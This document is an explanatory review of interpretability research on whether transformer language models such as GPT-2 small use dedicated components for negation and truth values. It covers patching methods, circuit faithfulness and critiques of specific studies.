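# Whether language models use dedicated mechanisms for negation and truth values

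## The question, the model parts it concerns, and what "dedicated" means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next word. GPT-2, Llama and Gemma are all language models built on the transformer architecture. Negation is an awkward case for such a network because a short word such as "not" changes which continuations are right while leaving the rest of the sentence the same. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, has studied negation closely only in the last few years, and its results differ. Some researchers have found a few parts that seem to exist specifically for negation, while others have found parts that do the same job in many unrelated tasks, or a computation spread over much of the network.

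The general question is older than these models. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks that select individual weights of a network to find the subnetwork responsible for a given function, and reported that common networks fail to reuse such subnetworks. The answer also matters in practice, because methods for editing what a model knows, or for making it safer by changing its internals, often assume that one can alter the parts behind one ability without affecting the rest. Li and Subramani (2026) question that assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using measurements discussed below.

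### Three abilities that share the word "negation"

A reader can try two prompts on any model:

> Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is

> What is not the capital of Spain?

Saraipour and Zhang (2025) used the prompt about opposites in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, a study of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The right next word is "false". Knowledge of the world doesn't help, since A and B have no content. The task requires flipping a truth value: the model has to find the value that the text gives to A, take account of "opposites", and produce the opposite value, a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

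The question about Spain comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). It has many right answers. To exclude an answer, the model must recall a fact (Madrid), keep it out of its reply, and still name something suitable, such as Paris. Recent models are bad at this. Yoon and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and asked again. The eight models they tested repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases; the figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. A person asked such a question in conversation might suspect a typing error, so some of these repeats may be less serious failures than they appear, although Yoon and colleagues checked the questions for grammar and for a clear meaning.

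Neither prompt requires the model to judge whether a negated sentence is true. "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false, and "Paris is not the capital of Spain" is true. Both sentences have the same polarity, meaning that both are negated rather than affirmative, so the model can't judge them by polarity alone and must combine it with a fact. Research on this ability tends to look for where a model represents truth. For example, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that Marks and Tegmark located representations of truth in LLaMA-2 by swapping internal states between runs.

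A model can have some of the three abilities without the others. Saraipour and Zhang note that GPT-2 small cannot coherently answer "True or False? Dogs have four legs", but it favours the right word on their prompts about opposites. A circuit that flips "true" to "false" in that model is therefore no evidence that the model can tell true sentences from false ones.

### How a transformer produces its next word

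A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, a vector. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every part of the model reads from it and adds its own output back. The parts come in layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs in all. If *x*ᵢ₋₁ is the stream on entry to layer *i*, then on exit it is

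*x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ₋₁ + heads(*x*ᵢ₋₁) + MLP(*x*ᵢ₋₁ + heads(*x*ᵢ₋₁)).

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, using two separate calculations. The first, which papers call the QK (query and key) circuit, determines how strongly the head attends to each available position. The current position supplies a query vector, each available position supplies a key vector, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The second, the OV (output and value) circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the result into the stream. The separation matters for negation because two heads can attend to the same word with opposite effects. At the end of the prompt about opposites, one head may attend to "true" and raise its score, while another attends to "true" and lowers it. A head that lowers the score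 of the word it attends to is called a negative head.

An MLP transforms the information at a single position. It consists of units called neurons, thousands per layer in current models. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the response. Because an MLP uses only the information at its own position, the word "not" can influence the answer only if attention heads carry its effect to the end of the prompt, directly or through other words.

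*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares negation with plain recall of facts. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each make "Italy" more likely independently, and the model can simply add their effects. "Not" doesn't favour any particular answer, because it can go with any concept, so the model must also combine it somewhere with whatever it denies.

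After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one column per word in its vocabulary. The results are the raw scores, or logits, and exponentiating and normalising them gives probabilities. The normalising factor cancels when one compares two words, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

P(right) / P(wrong) = e^(logit(right) − logit(wrong)).

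The gap in the exponent is the logit difference, the standard measure in this research. Saraipour and Zhang also used an easier prompt, in which statement B "matches" statement A, and GPT-2 small's average logit difference on it was 1.86. Since e^1.86 is about 6.4, the right word was typically 6.4 times as likely as the wrong one, which would give it a probability of about 86% if those were the only two possible words. On the prompt about opposites, the average was 1.21, so the right word was typically about 3.4 times as likely. Both figures are averages over 500 prompts, and the model can still favor the wrong word on individual prompts.

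Researchers prefer logits to probabilities because the parts of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, and these contributions also add, almost exactly, in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a part which adds 2 to one logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that a logit difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. This ambiguity matters little in most tasks, but it matters for negation because one of the main points in dispute is whether a model lowers "true" or raises "false", and both change the logit difference in the same way.

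### The experimental methods, on one prompt

All the standard methods can be tried on the prompt about opposites, which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "false".

The logit lens treats an internal vector as if it were the final one. A researcher takes the output of one head at the last position, applies the final normalisation and the vocabulary matrix, and looks at the resulting ranking of words. If "true" lands near the bottom, the head is lowering the score of "true". The method shows which words a vector would favour if the model stopped there, but not how later layers use the vector. The ranking may look like noise even when the vector carries information that those layers use.

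A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on internal vectors from many prompts, for instance to predict whether statement B is true or false. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The vector may also carry traces of the prompt's length or opening letter that no later part of the model uses, and the probe may rely on something correlated with the truth value, such as the presence of the word "opposites". To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the vector and see how the answer changes.

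Ablation does this in the crudest way, by switching a part off. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over a set of prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Zhou and colleagues use a gentler variant called attention sinking, which lets a head look only at the first token and the current one, so it can't bring in information from other tokens. If the preference for "false" shrinks when a head is ablated, the model was relying on that head, but ablation doesn't show why. The head could matter because it deals with English text, with statements named by letters, with truth values, or with the relation between two statements, since the prompt contains all of these.

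Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an internal state with the state from a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as three runs. The first two use prompts that differ in a single respect, and the third repeats one of those prompts with a state from the other run substituted in. The parts this identifies depend on how the prompts differ. Changing "Statement A is true" to "Statement A is false" identifies the parts that carry the truth value, including any head that only copies A's value. Changing "opposites" to "identical" identifies the parts that respond to the relation between the statements. The second comparison bears more closely on negation, though both changes flip the correct answer and both can look like a search for "the negation circuit".

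The direction of the patch matters too. Noising puts a state from the altered prompt into the original run to see whether the right answer breaks. Denoising puts a state from the original prompt into the altered run to see whether the answer "false" returns. If noising breaks the answer, the state was necessary, and if denoising restores it, the state was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. Suppose that answering "false" requires two heads. Noising either head then breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If instead either head is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one has no visible effect, and a researcher who only noised single heads would conclude that neither matters.

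Ordinary patching lets a changed state affect everything downstream, while path patching limits the change to one connection between two components. Researchers can use path patching to tell whether a head in layer 9 affects the answer directly or through the MLP in layer 10, which ordinary patching cannot always distinguish. Path patching does not by itself show what information travels along the connection. In large models, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all parts at once from gradients instead of testing each part in a separate run.

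Researchers use such experiments to assemble a circuit, a subset of heads and MLPs that they claim carries out the task. They then ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Saraipour and Zhang define faithfulness as the gap between the average logit differences of model and circuit, so lower is better. They also report the percentage of performance recovered, which is roughly 85% for a circuit of five heads and four MLPs in GPT-2 small on opposites. Such figures apply to the prompts in the experiment, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and of altered prompt can change which parts appear important.

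### Five tests for a dedicated mechanism

A dedicated mechanism, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is a set of components that negation or truth evaluation needs across wordings and tasks, and that little else needs. No agreed procedure exists for establishing this. The following tests are a collection from common practice:

1. Few components carry the ability.
2. Removing those components breaks the ability.
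3. The components suffice on their own, with the rest of the model ablated.
4. Removing them spares other abilities.
5. The same components serve across different wordings and different tasks that involve negation.

The first three have the longest history. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned closely related criteria into statistical tests: a circuit should match the full model's performance, the model should lose the ability without it, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. (A circuit can meet the last requirement without being small, since it could need half the model.) Two circuits written into a network by hand passed all the tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none. These were strict versions of the tests, and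 the discovered circuits were still far better than random selections of parts, but well-known circuits evidently meet the ideal only in part.

The damage from removing a circuit must also be compared with a baseline, because removing any sizeable set of parts makes a model worse at most things. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, and count only the damage beyond what removing the random set causes.

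Removing a dedicated mechanism should also leave other abilities intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a successful example outside negation, from ablations across 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons that language tasks rely on disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks from other domains by less than 0.5%. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results that varied by task. Removing the components for facts about countries left accuracy elsewhere at or near 100% in most cases, but removing those for changing verb forms hurt every task, lowering accuracy to as little as 62–73%.

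Li and Subramani ran the same kind of check on circuits for six tasks, one of them Boolean logic, in five models. When the circuits were made of heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different method of finding the circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly between examples of it. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Whether a mechanism counts as dedicated can therefore depend on the size of the unit tested, so evidence that a head is dedicated to negation doesn't establish that particular neurons are, or the reverse.

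Serving across wordings and tasks is the most demanding of the five. In the mild version, the same parts must matter when "not" becomes "never" or "by no means". In the full version, a part that turns "true" into "false" must also help to keep Madrid out of an answer about Spain. A model might have one dedicated mechanism for flipping truth values and an unrelated one for excluding answers, so the full version could seem too strict. Finding both would be a real result, but each would cover only a narrow skill, and calling either one the model's mechanism for negation would be an overstatement.

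Papers that describe components as "specialised" often apply only the first two or three tests. Yoon and colleagues attribute negation to "specialized attention heads and MLP neurons". In Google's Gemma 3-12B, they rank neurons by how much each one shifts the model from the original answer to an alternative. The top 1% of the neurons they considered account for 39.7% of the positive effect, and undoing the changes in selected heads and neurons moves the model's preference more than doing the same to random ones. The high-ranking parts also recur across datasets and kinds of answer, which partly meets the fifth test, at least for excluding an answer. But that 1% is 3,533 neurons, most of the positive effect lies outside them, and neither the ranking nor the comparison with random parts shows what those neurons do when a prompt contains no negation.

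### Three readings of the evidence

One view is that a few specialised components perform negation, and that a researcher can identify them and switch them off. A second view is that negation reuses general-purpose components, such as attention heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to, when the prompt activates them. A third view is that the model computes negation in stages, with different layers representing the "not", combining it with what it negates, and turning the result into an answer, so no single part can be called the negation mechanism.

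These are interpretations of the evidence more than positions researchers have declared, and more than one may hold for the same model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) sorted the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by how much each of 12 tasks depends on them. One set was important to all 12, while heads in the later layers tended to serve a single task or a group of related tasks.

A single paper can also support two views. The study by Yoon and colleagues reports specialised heads and neurons, but it also traces a route through Gemma 3-12B that would ordinarily be called a computation in stages. The effect of "not" passes to words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, reaches the end of the prompt around layers 22 to 25, and only then changes what the heads and neurons do. Saraipour and Zhang call their circuits "syllogism-specific", but one of the main parts of their circuit for opposites is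 a head that earlier researchers had already found lowering the scores of names in a task unrelated to truth.

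## The case that a few specialised components perform negation

The most detailed evidence for a specialised negation mechanism comes from GPT-2 small. Saraipour and Zhang gave the model three kinds of prompt, which they call simple, opposite and complex syllogisms, and traced the attention heads and MLPs that produced each answer. Each prompt gives one lettered statement a truth value, relates another statement to it, and leaves the other statement's value blank. This differs from an Aristotelian syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises about categories (all Greeks are human and all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal).

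The simple prompt is:

> Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is

The opposite prompt, quoted in the previous section, begins "Statement A and statement B are opposites". The complex prompt adds a distractor, "Statement C is false", before the last sentence of the simple prompt, so it contains both truth words. Saraipour and Zhang varied the letters and truth values to make 500 prompts of each kind. GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 1.86 on simple prompts, 1.31 on complex ones and 1.21 on opposite ones.

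### Simple prompts: find the truth word and copy it

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 7.2 is head 2 of layer 7. To find the heads that matter, Saraipour and Zhang used path patching from each head to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. A direct path in this method may run through MLPs but not through other heads.

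On simple prompts, heads 7.2, 9.1, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.4 contributed most, and the MLPs contributed very little. At the final "is", a head's QK circuit gives a high score to the truth word earlier in the prompt, and its OV circuit then copies that word into the residual stream, which raises the word's logit. Saraipour and Zhang call these heads Truth Heads. A circuit made only of Truth Heads had an average logit difference of 1.93, slightly higher than the whole model's.

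The task only requires copying, because a simple prompt contains one truth word and the right answer is to repeat it. Saraipour and Zhang nevertheless credit GPT-2 with a "logical understanding of equivalence", because the heads also give a high attention score to the pairing of a statement's letter with the word "matches". That score is weak evidence for the claim. The letter of statement B occurs twice, and "matches" comes right after its first occurrence. A head that attends from a repeated word to whatever followed it last time would produce the same score with any verb in that place.

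Three other heads, 9.7, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same truth word but lower its score. On simple prompts they hinder the model, and mean-ablating head 10.7 even improves its performance. Saraipour and Zhang guessed that such heads might be useful when the right answer is the other truth word, and tested this with the opposite prompts.

### Opposite prompts: lower "true", then raise "false"

The harmful heads become helpful on opposite prompts. Heads 9.7 and 10.7 again attend from the final "is" to the truth word, and again write something that lowers that word's logit. Saraipour and Zhang applied the logit lens to what head 10.7 writes about "true". They found "true", "True", "TRUE" and "untrue" at the bottom of the ranking, and unrelated words such as "depot" and "carp" at the top. After the MLP of layer 10, "true" and "false" were both at the top. They interpret the suppression of "true"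 as a signal that leads the MLPs to promote the opposite word, "false". They call the heads Negative Truth Heads and the MLPs Truth Logit Rescalers.

These components are a good candidate for a specialised mechanism because there are so few of them, only five of the 144 heads and four of the 12 MLPs. They also do something that copying can't, since the word "false" appears nowhere in the prompt. The reversal is what one would expect from a component that lowers the score of whichever truth word it finds, because lowering "true" is wrong when the statements match but helps when they are opposites.

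The ranking doesn't show that the MLP raises "false" more than "true", though, because both words are at the top and "true" is listed first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heads leave "true" at −3 and "false" at 0, level with thousands of other words. If an MLP then adds 5 to both, "true" rises to 2 and "false" to 5. That explains why "false" beats "carp" but not why it beats "true", because the gap between the two was already 3 before the MLP. Yet Saraipour and Zhang found that ablating the MLPs significantly reduces performance, which they measure by that gap. The MLPs must therefore do more than raise both words equally. The ranking is compatible with two possibilities. The MLPs might raise "false" more than "true", as Saraipour and Zhang's explanation requires, or they might affect the gap through the final normalisation, which rescales every logit difference by a common factor.

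The lists of heads also differ. Path patching identified 7.3, 8.8, 8.10, 9.7 and 10.7 as the heads whose removal hurt performance most, but head 8.8 promotes the word it attends to. The heads that suppress the word they attend to are 7.3, 8.10, 9.7, 10.7 and 11.10. Saraipour and Zhang describe their circuit as the suppressing heads plus the associated MLPs, five heads and four MLPs in all. However, the five suppressing heads are in five different layers, while the five heads from the patching experiment are in four, which would fit the number of MLPs better. Anyone trying to replicate the circuit would have to guess which five heads are in it.

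A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't establish how the word "opposites" changes the model's answer. The suppressing heads also lower the truth word in simple prompts, but there the copying heads outweigh them, so something must change their relative strength when the statements are opposites. Saraipour and Zhang report that earlier heads have no significant influence on the queries of the suppressing heads, which rules out one obvious route. Head 10.7 gives a moderate score to the first piece of the word "opposites" (0.46, against 0.89 for "true"), and the signal may enter there, but the paper doesn't follow this up.

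The model also may not need the word at all. The simple template gives the truth value first and then the relation. The opposite template reverses this order, so the prompt ends "Statement A is true. Statement B is". A model could continue this with "false" because texts that go through statements one by one often contrast them. Keeping the order fixed and changing only the relation would separate the two explanations. The appendix lists a "complex opposite" template that differs from a complex one only in the relation, but the paper reports no results for it.

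### Complex prompts: deal with the distractor

Complex prompts contain no negation. Both truth words are in the text and the model has to choose the right one, yet many of the same parts matter as on opposite prompts, including the MLPs of layers 8, 9 and 10. Saraipour and Zhang trace the computation from the early layers onwards:

1. Heads in layer 0 attend to repeated statement names, such as the second "Statement B", and so mark where a statement comes up again.
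2. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 look from the unfinished last sentence back to an earlier sentence with the same name, which links the conclusion to its premise.
3. Heads 9.7, 10.7 and 11.10 attend to both truth words, but more to the distractor's, and lower what they attend to.
4. Heads 7.3, 8.8 and 8.10 attend only to the distractor's truth word. Some of these heads lower it, as 8.10 does, which favours the right answer, while 8.8 raises it.

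The heads in steps 3 and 4 receive input from the same early heads but don't influence each other. The circuit still works when Saraipour and Zhang ablate either group. Head 8.8 is puzzling here, as it was on opposite prompts, because patching identifies it as helpful even though it raises the wrong word. Its output may reach the answer through an MLP that reverses its effect, a route that path patching would still classify as direct, but the paper doesn't trace such a route.

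Matching names in steps 1 and 2 is the most reasoning-like part of the three circuits, but the template allows a shortcut. The distractor always comes after the real premise, and in the harder version it always has the opposite truth value, so lowering the score of the most recent truth word gives the right answer without matching names.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit depended on such a regularity. Their task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name as well, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. A comparable test for negation would put the distractor first.

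### Checking the faithfulness figures

Saraipour and Zhang's claim that these circuits suffice rests on faithfulness, and their figures for it disagree. According to the abstract, a circuit of five heads achieves over 90% of the model's performance. The introduction gives 90% for a circuit of three heads on simple prompts, but the main text names five Truth Heads for that task. For opposite prompts, the text reports roughly 85%. The tables in the appendix, where the same circuits serve as a baseline for other word pairs, give different results again:

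| Circuit | Recovery claimed | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, main text | 90% or more | 1.86 | 1.93 | 104% |
| Simple, appendix | no separate claim | 1.84 | 1.92 | 105% |
| Opposite, appendix | about 85% (main text) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 104% |

Part of the confusion comes from the metric, a gap in logits that Saraipour and Zhang report as a percentage. Wang and colleagues, who defined the metric, showed how to convert it. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's average of 3.56, or 13%, and so achieved 87%. The same conversion gives about 96% for the opposite circuit in the appendix, not 85%. A different sample of prompts or choice of heads might explain the mismatch.

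In the appendix figures, the circuits perform better than claimed and even score higher than the full model. This makes sense for the simple circuit, since it leaves out heads like 10.7 that work against the right answer. But a higher score still means the circuit behaves differently from the model, and calling it "104% of performance" makes that discrepancy look like a strength.

A small gap is also weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately naive circuit for their name task, and its gap was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of their full 26-head circuit. When they removed further heads from both the naive circuit and the model, the circuit behaved quite differently from the model, which had backup heads that the circuit lacked. Saraipour and Zhang report no such test for the opposite circuit. Their result is evidence that a few parts can produce the right average,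 but other parts of the model may do the same job.

### "True" becomes "false" more easily than the reverse

Saraipour and Zhang briefly mention a further problem that is not visible in the averages. On opposite prompts, GPT-2 small turns "true" into "false" more reliably than it turns "false" into "true". When statement A is false, the model's preferred answer for statement B is often still "false".

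Their paper doesn't give separate scores for the two cases, but invented numbers show why they matter. Suppose the 500 opposite prompts divide equally, and the logit difference is +3.4 when statement A is true and −1.0 when it is false. The average is

(3.4 − 1.0) / 2 = 1.2,

almost exactly the reported figure. A model with these scores would answer "false" to every prompt and be right half the time. A positive average is therefore compatible with a model that never once turns "false" into "true".

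Such a model can still respond to the premise. In the example, it prefers "false" by 3.4 logits when statement A is true and by only 1.0 when A is false, so the premise moves the preference in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer. If A is true in half the prompts, a constant preference for "false" helps on that half and hurts equally on the other, so it cancels out of the average. The reported average of 1.21 then means that switching A from "false" to "true" moves the model's preference by about 2.4 logits towards "false". On simple prompts, the same switch moves it by about 3.7 logits towards "true". I think these opposite effects are better evidence for some kind of inversion than the faithfulness figures are, subject to the doubt about word order.

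The same numbers show a weakness in the faithfulness test. A circuit that scored +1.2 on both halves would count as perfectly faithful because it would match the model's average, even though it would get right every prompt that the model gets wrong.

A success rate for each half would settle how well the negation works. Wang and colleagues reported a success rate along with their average, finding that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. The success rate for one half can be misleading on its own. In *A negation detection assessment of GPTs*, Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 whether one sentence negated another, using 360 pairs, half of which were real negations. The model labelled every pair a negation, so it detected 100% of the negations but had an overall accuracy of 50%.

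Saraipour and Zhang suggest that the asymmetry comes from a bias in how the training text uses truth values. They note that the outputs of heads 8.8 and 8.10 on complex prompts also differ between "true" and "false", but they haven't analysed the connection rigorously. The asymmetry limits their account of the mechanism. If the suppressing heads lowered "false" as effectively as they lower "true", the model should flip in both directions. The logit-lens example they give for head 10.7 shows only the suppression of "true".

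### A second study finds different heads

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) also conclude that a small set of heads in GPT-2 small is responsible for negation, but they use ordinary sentences. They used eight templates, on topics such as capitals, jobs, likes and abilities, to build 12,000 pairs of an affirmative sentence and its negation. The negations take seven forms, including "not", "never", "doesn't" and "cannot".

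Their measure, the Negation Effect Score (NES), compares the probability of one target word *t* after an affirmative opening *a* and after its negated counterpart *n*:

NES = log P(*t* | *a*) − log P(*t* | *n*).

If a model gave the target "France" a probability of 40% after "Paris is the capital of" and 10% after "Paris is not the capital of" (invented figures), the score would be log 4, or about 1.4. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score like this as a failure, showing weak sensitivity to negation, although most people would call the drop in probability a sensible response to "not". They count a negative score, which means that the target has become more probable after the negation, as a success.

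That convention would suit false affirmative sentences, such as one placing Paris in Germany, but it seems to be the wrong way round for true ones. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) tried to improve BERT, an earlier language model, by adding a training objective that uses negated sentences to push word probabilities down. The goal of their method is a fall in probability after "not", and such a fall makes the NES positive.

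The choice of sign changes what the baseline results mean. On the template about capitals, GPT-2 small had an average score of 2.04 and, by Al Mofael and colleagues' criterion, a failure rate of 100%. Yet negation made the target less probable in every example, typically by a factor of nearly eight. The template about driving vehicles had the lowest failure rate, about 25%, because negation usually made the target more probable there. Neither interpretation shows that the model answered correctly, since the score measures a change in probability, not which word is most probable. Yoon and colleagues found that newer models can still give the original answer after a negation.

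To locate the mechanism, Al Mofael and colleagues used 1,340 pairs from the template about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and kept 402 of them for testing. They recorded attention outputs at the last word of the affirmative opening and inserted them at the same point in the negated run, first layer by layer and then head by head. The effect peaked around layers 4 and 5, and heads 5.11 and 4.4 stood out. Setting the top-ranked heads to zero raised the score, and replacing their outputs with those from the affirmative run raised it further. Intervening on random heads had almost no effect, so the ranking picked out heads that matter for this measure.

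Only the negated run changes in these experiments, so the score can rise only if the target becomes less probable after the negation. Zeroing the heads therefore made "jump" a less likely continuation of "cannot", which suggests that the heads normally support the target word despite the negation. Al Mofael and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, suggesting that the heads mainly encode a preference for affirmative statements and that removing them can help the model handle the negation correctly. If so, the heads hinder negation more than they perform it.

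The second intervention, which they call "rescue", is no easier to interpret. They take it as proof that the heads carry affirmative evidence. But on the abilities template, the target was on average more probable after the affirmative opening, with a mean score of 0.96. If the smaller balanced set resembles the whole template, a patch that made the negated run more like the affirmative one should have made the target more probable and lowered the score towards zero, but the score rose. The intervention also does not show that the heads suffice for negation, because the rest of the model was still running. Saraipour and Zhang do test whether their circuits suffice, whatever other problems those circuits have.

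Zeroing the heads raised the score for all five forms of negation in the held-out sentences, from "never" to "can't", so their effect doesn't depend on a single negative word. The evidence outside the template is very thin. Al Mofael and colleagues found the opposite effect on xNot360, Nguyen and colleagues' set of 360 pairs. Zeroing eight heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and rescue brought it to 0.764. A change of 0.007 alters a word's probability by less than 1%.

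Al Mofael and colleagues attribute the reversal to the richer contexts of naturally occurring text. However, Nguyen and colleagues built xNot360 from templates too, and half of its pairs are deliberately not negations of each other. For instance, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam" doesn't negate the version without the two "nots". A score that treats every pair as an affirmative sentence and its negation therefore measures little about negation on that half of the data.

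### Do the studies agree on where negation happens?

The two studies of GPT-2 small each report a few heads, with none in common. Saraipour and Zhang's suppressing heads are in layers 7 to 11, whereas Al Mofael and colleagues' heads are in layers 4 and 5. Both papers mention layer 5, but they describe different heads there. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 link repeated statement names, while head 5.11 affects the word after "cannot".

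These findings needn't contradict each other. Path patching to the output favours late heads because it excludes effects that pass through other heads, whereas ordinary patching can detect much earlier heads. The tasks also differ, since one requires a truth value and the other measures the probability of a verb. If the tasks explain the difference, though, each set of heads serves only a narrow skill. A simple check would be to ablate heads 9.7 and 10.7 on the sentences about abilities, and heads 5.11 and 4.4 on the prompts about opposites.

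A third set of experiments on the same model points to late layers, though not to components reserved for negation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched whole layers and measured the effect on whether a probe classed a sentence as positive or negative in sentiment. Changing "nice" to "not nice" had its strongest effect in layer 11. But layers 9 to 11 were the three most influential for 13 of the 15 kinds of context that Hatua tested, including sarcasm and stacked intensifiers. The probe read the model's final layer, so patches in late layers passed through fewer layers before reaching it, which may explain some of the pattern.

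In larger models, the important heads tend to be in the middle or late layers. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they disabled attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation* finds the strongest heads in the middle to late layers of GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. These findings narrow the search, but each layer contains many heads, which may also have other functions.

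All of these experiments also raise the question of whether a reaction to "not" amounts to negation. Almost any added word shifts the probabilities of what follows. If "The bird can" becomes "The bird can quickly", the probability of "jump" will probably change, and a researcher could rank the heads behind that change in the same way. Al Mofael and colleagues compared the heads they identified with random heads, but they didn't compare negative words with neutral ones like "quickly". Negation depends on what is denied. "Not" should make "France" less likely in a sentence about Paris but leave it a good answer in a sentence about Berlin, and a head that merely responds to "not" would react the same way in both.

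In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present, so they studied the much larger Gemma-2-27B instead. Their prompts used invented words so that the model could not rely on facts it learned in training. They analysed the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal vector down into a few active "features" from a large dictionary, each ideally with one recognisable meaning.

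A small set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and Tariq and colleagues could invert the model's logical state by changing these features. This is the best support so far for specialised parts, because the features respond to expressions that differ in form but share a negative meaning. To count as dedicated, the features would also have to do little when a text contains no negation. Removing features in the early layers weakened the later representations by about 40%, so more than half of the strength of those representations did not depend on the removed features.

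## The case that general-purpose components are reused for negation

GPT-2 small may not need a dedicated component for negation. On this view, the heads that lower the score of "true" on opposite prompts generally lower the scores of words already in the text, and the prompt determines whether this amounts to negation. The main evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, which is old for this field, and comes from the GPT-2 family, but it concerns the same heads as Saraipour and Zhang's circuits.

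### The "Mary and John" circuit

Wang and colleagues call their name task, described earlier, indirect object identification. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the missing last word is "Mary", the indirect object of the verb. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 heads:

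1. Duplicate token heads look from the second "John" back to the first and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which look for what followed a word last time, supply the same information by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". These are heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.
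3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the score of "Mary". These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.
4. Negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

The circuit also includes backup heads, which take over the copying if a researcher ablates the name movers.

Wang and colleagues checked what the copying heads write by simulating perfect attention to a single name. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. These two heads therefore almost always suppress the name they attend to. They guessed that such heads hedge the model's predictions, because training penalises confident mistakes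 heavily.

Several of these heads reappear in the truth-value circuits:

| Head | Role with names | Role with truth values |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | Copies the truth word on simple prompts |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | Lower the names they attend to | Lower truth words on all three kinds of prompt |
| 7.3 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | Lowers the truth word on opposite prompts |
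| 8.10 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | Lowers the truth word on opposite prompts and the distractor's on complex ones |

At least four of the five suppressing heads on opposite prompts have a role in the names circuit. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because five heads chosen at random from the 60 in layers 7 to 11 would include, on average, only 0.75 of the nine listed in steps 2 to 4 (5 × 9/60).

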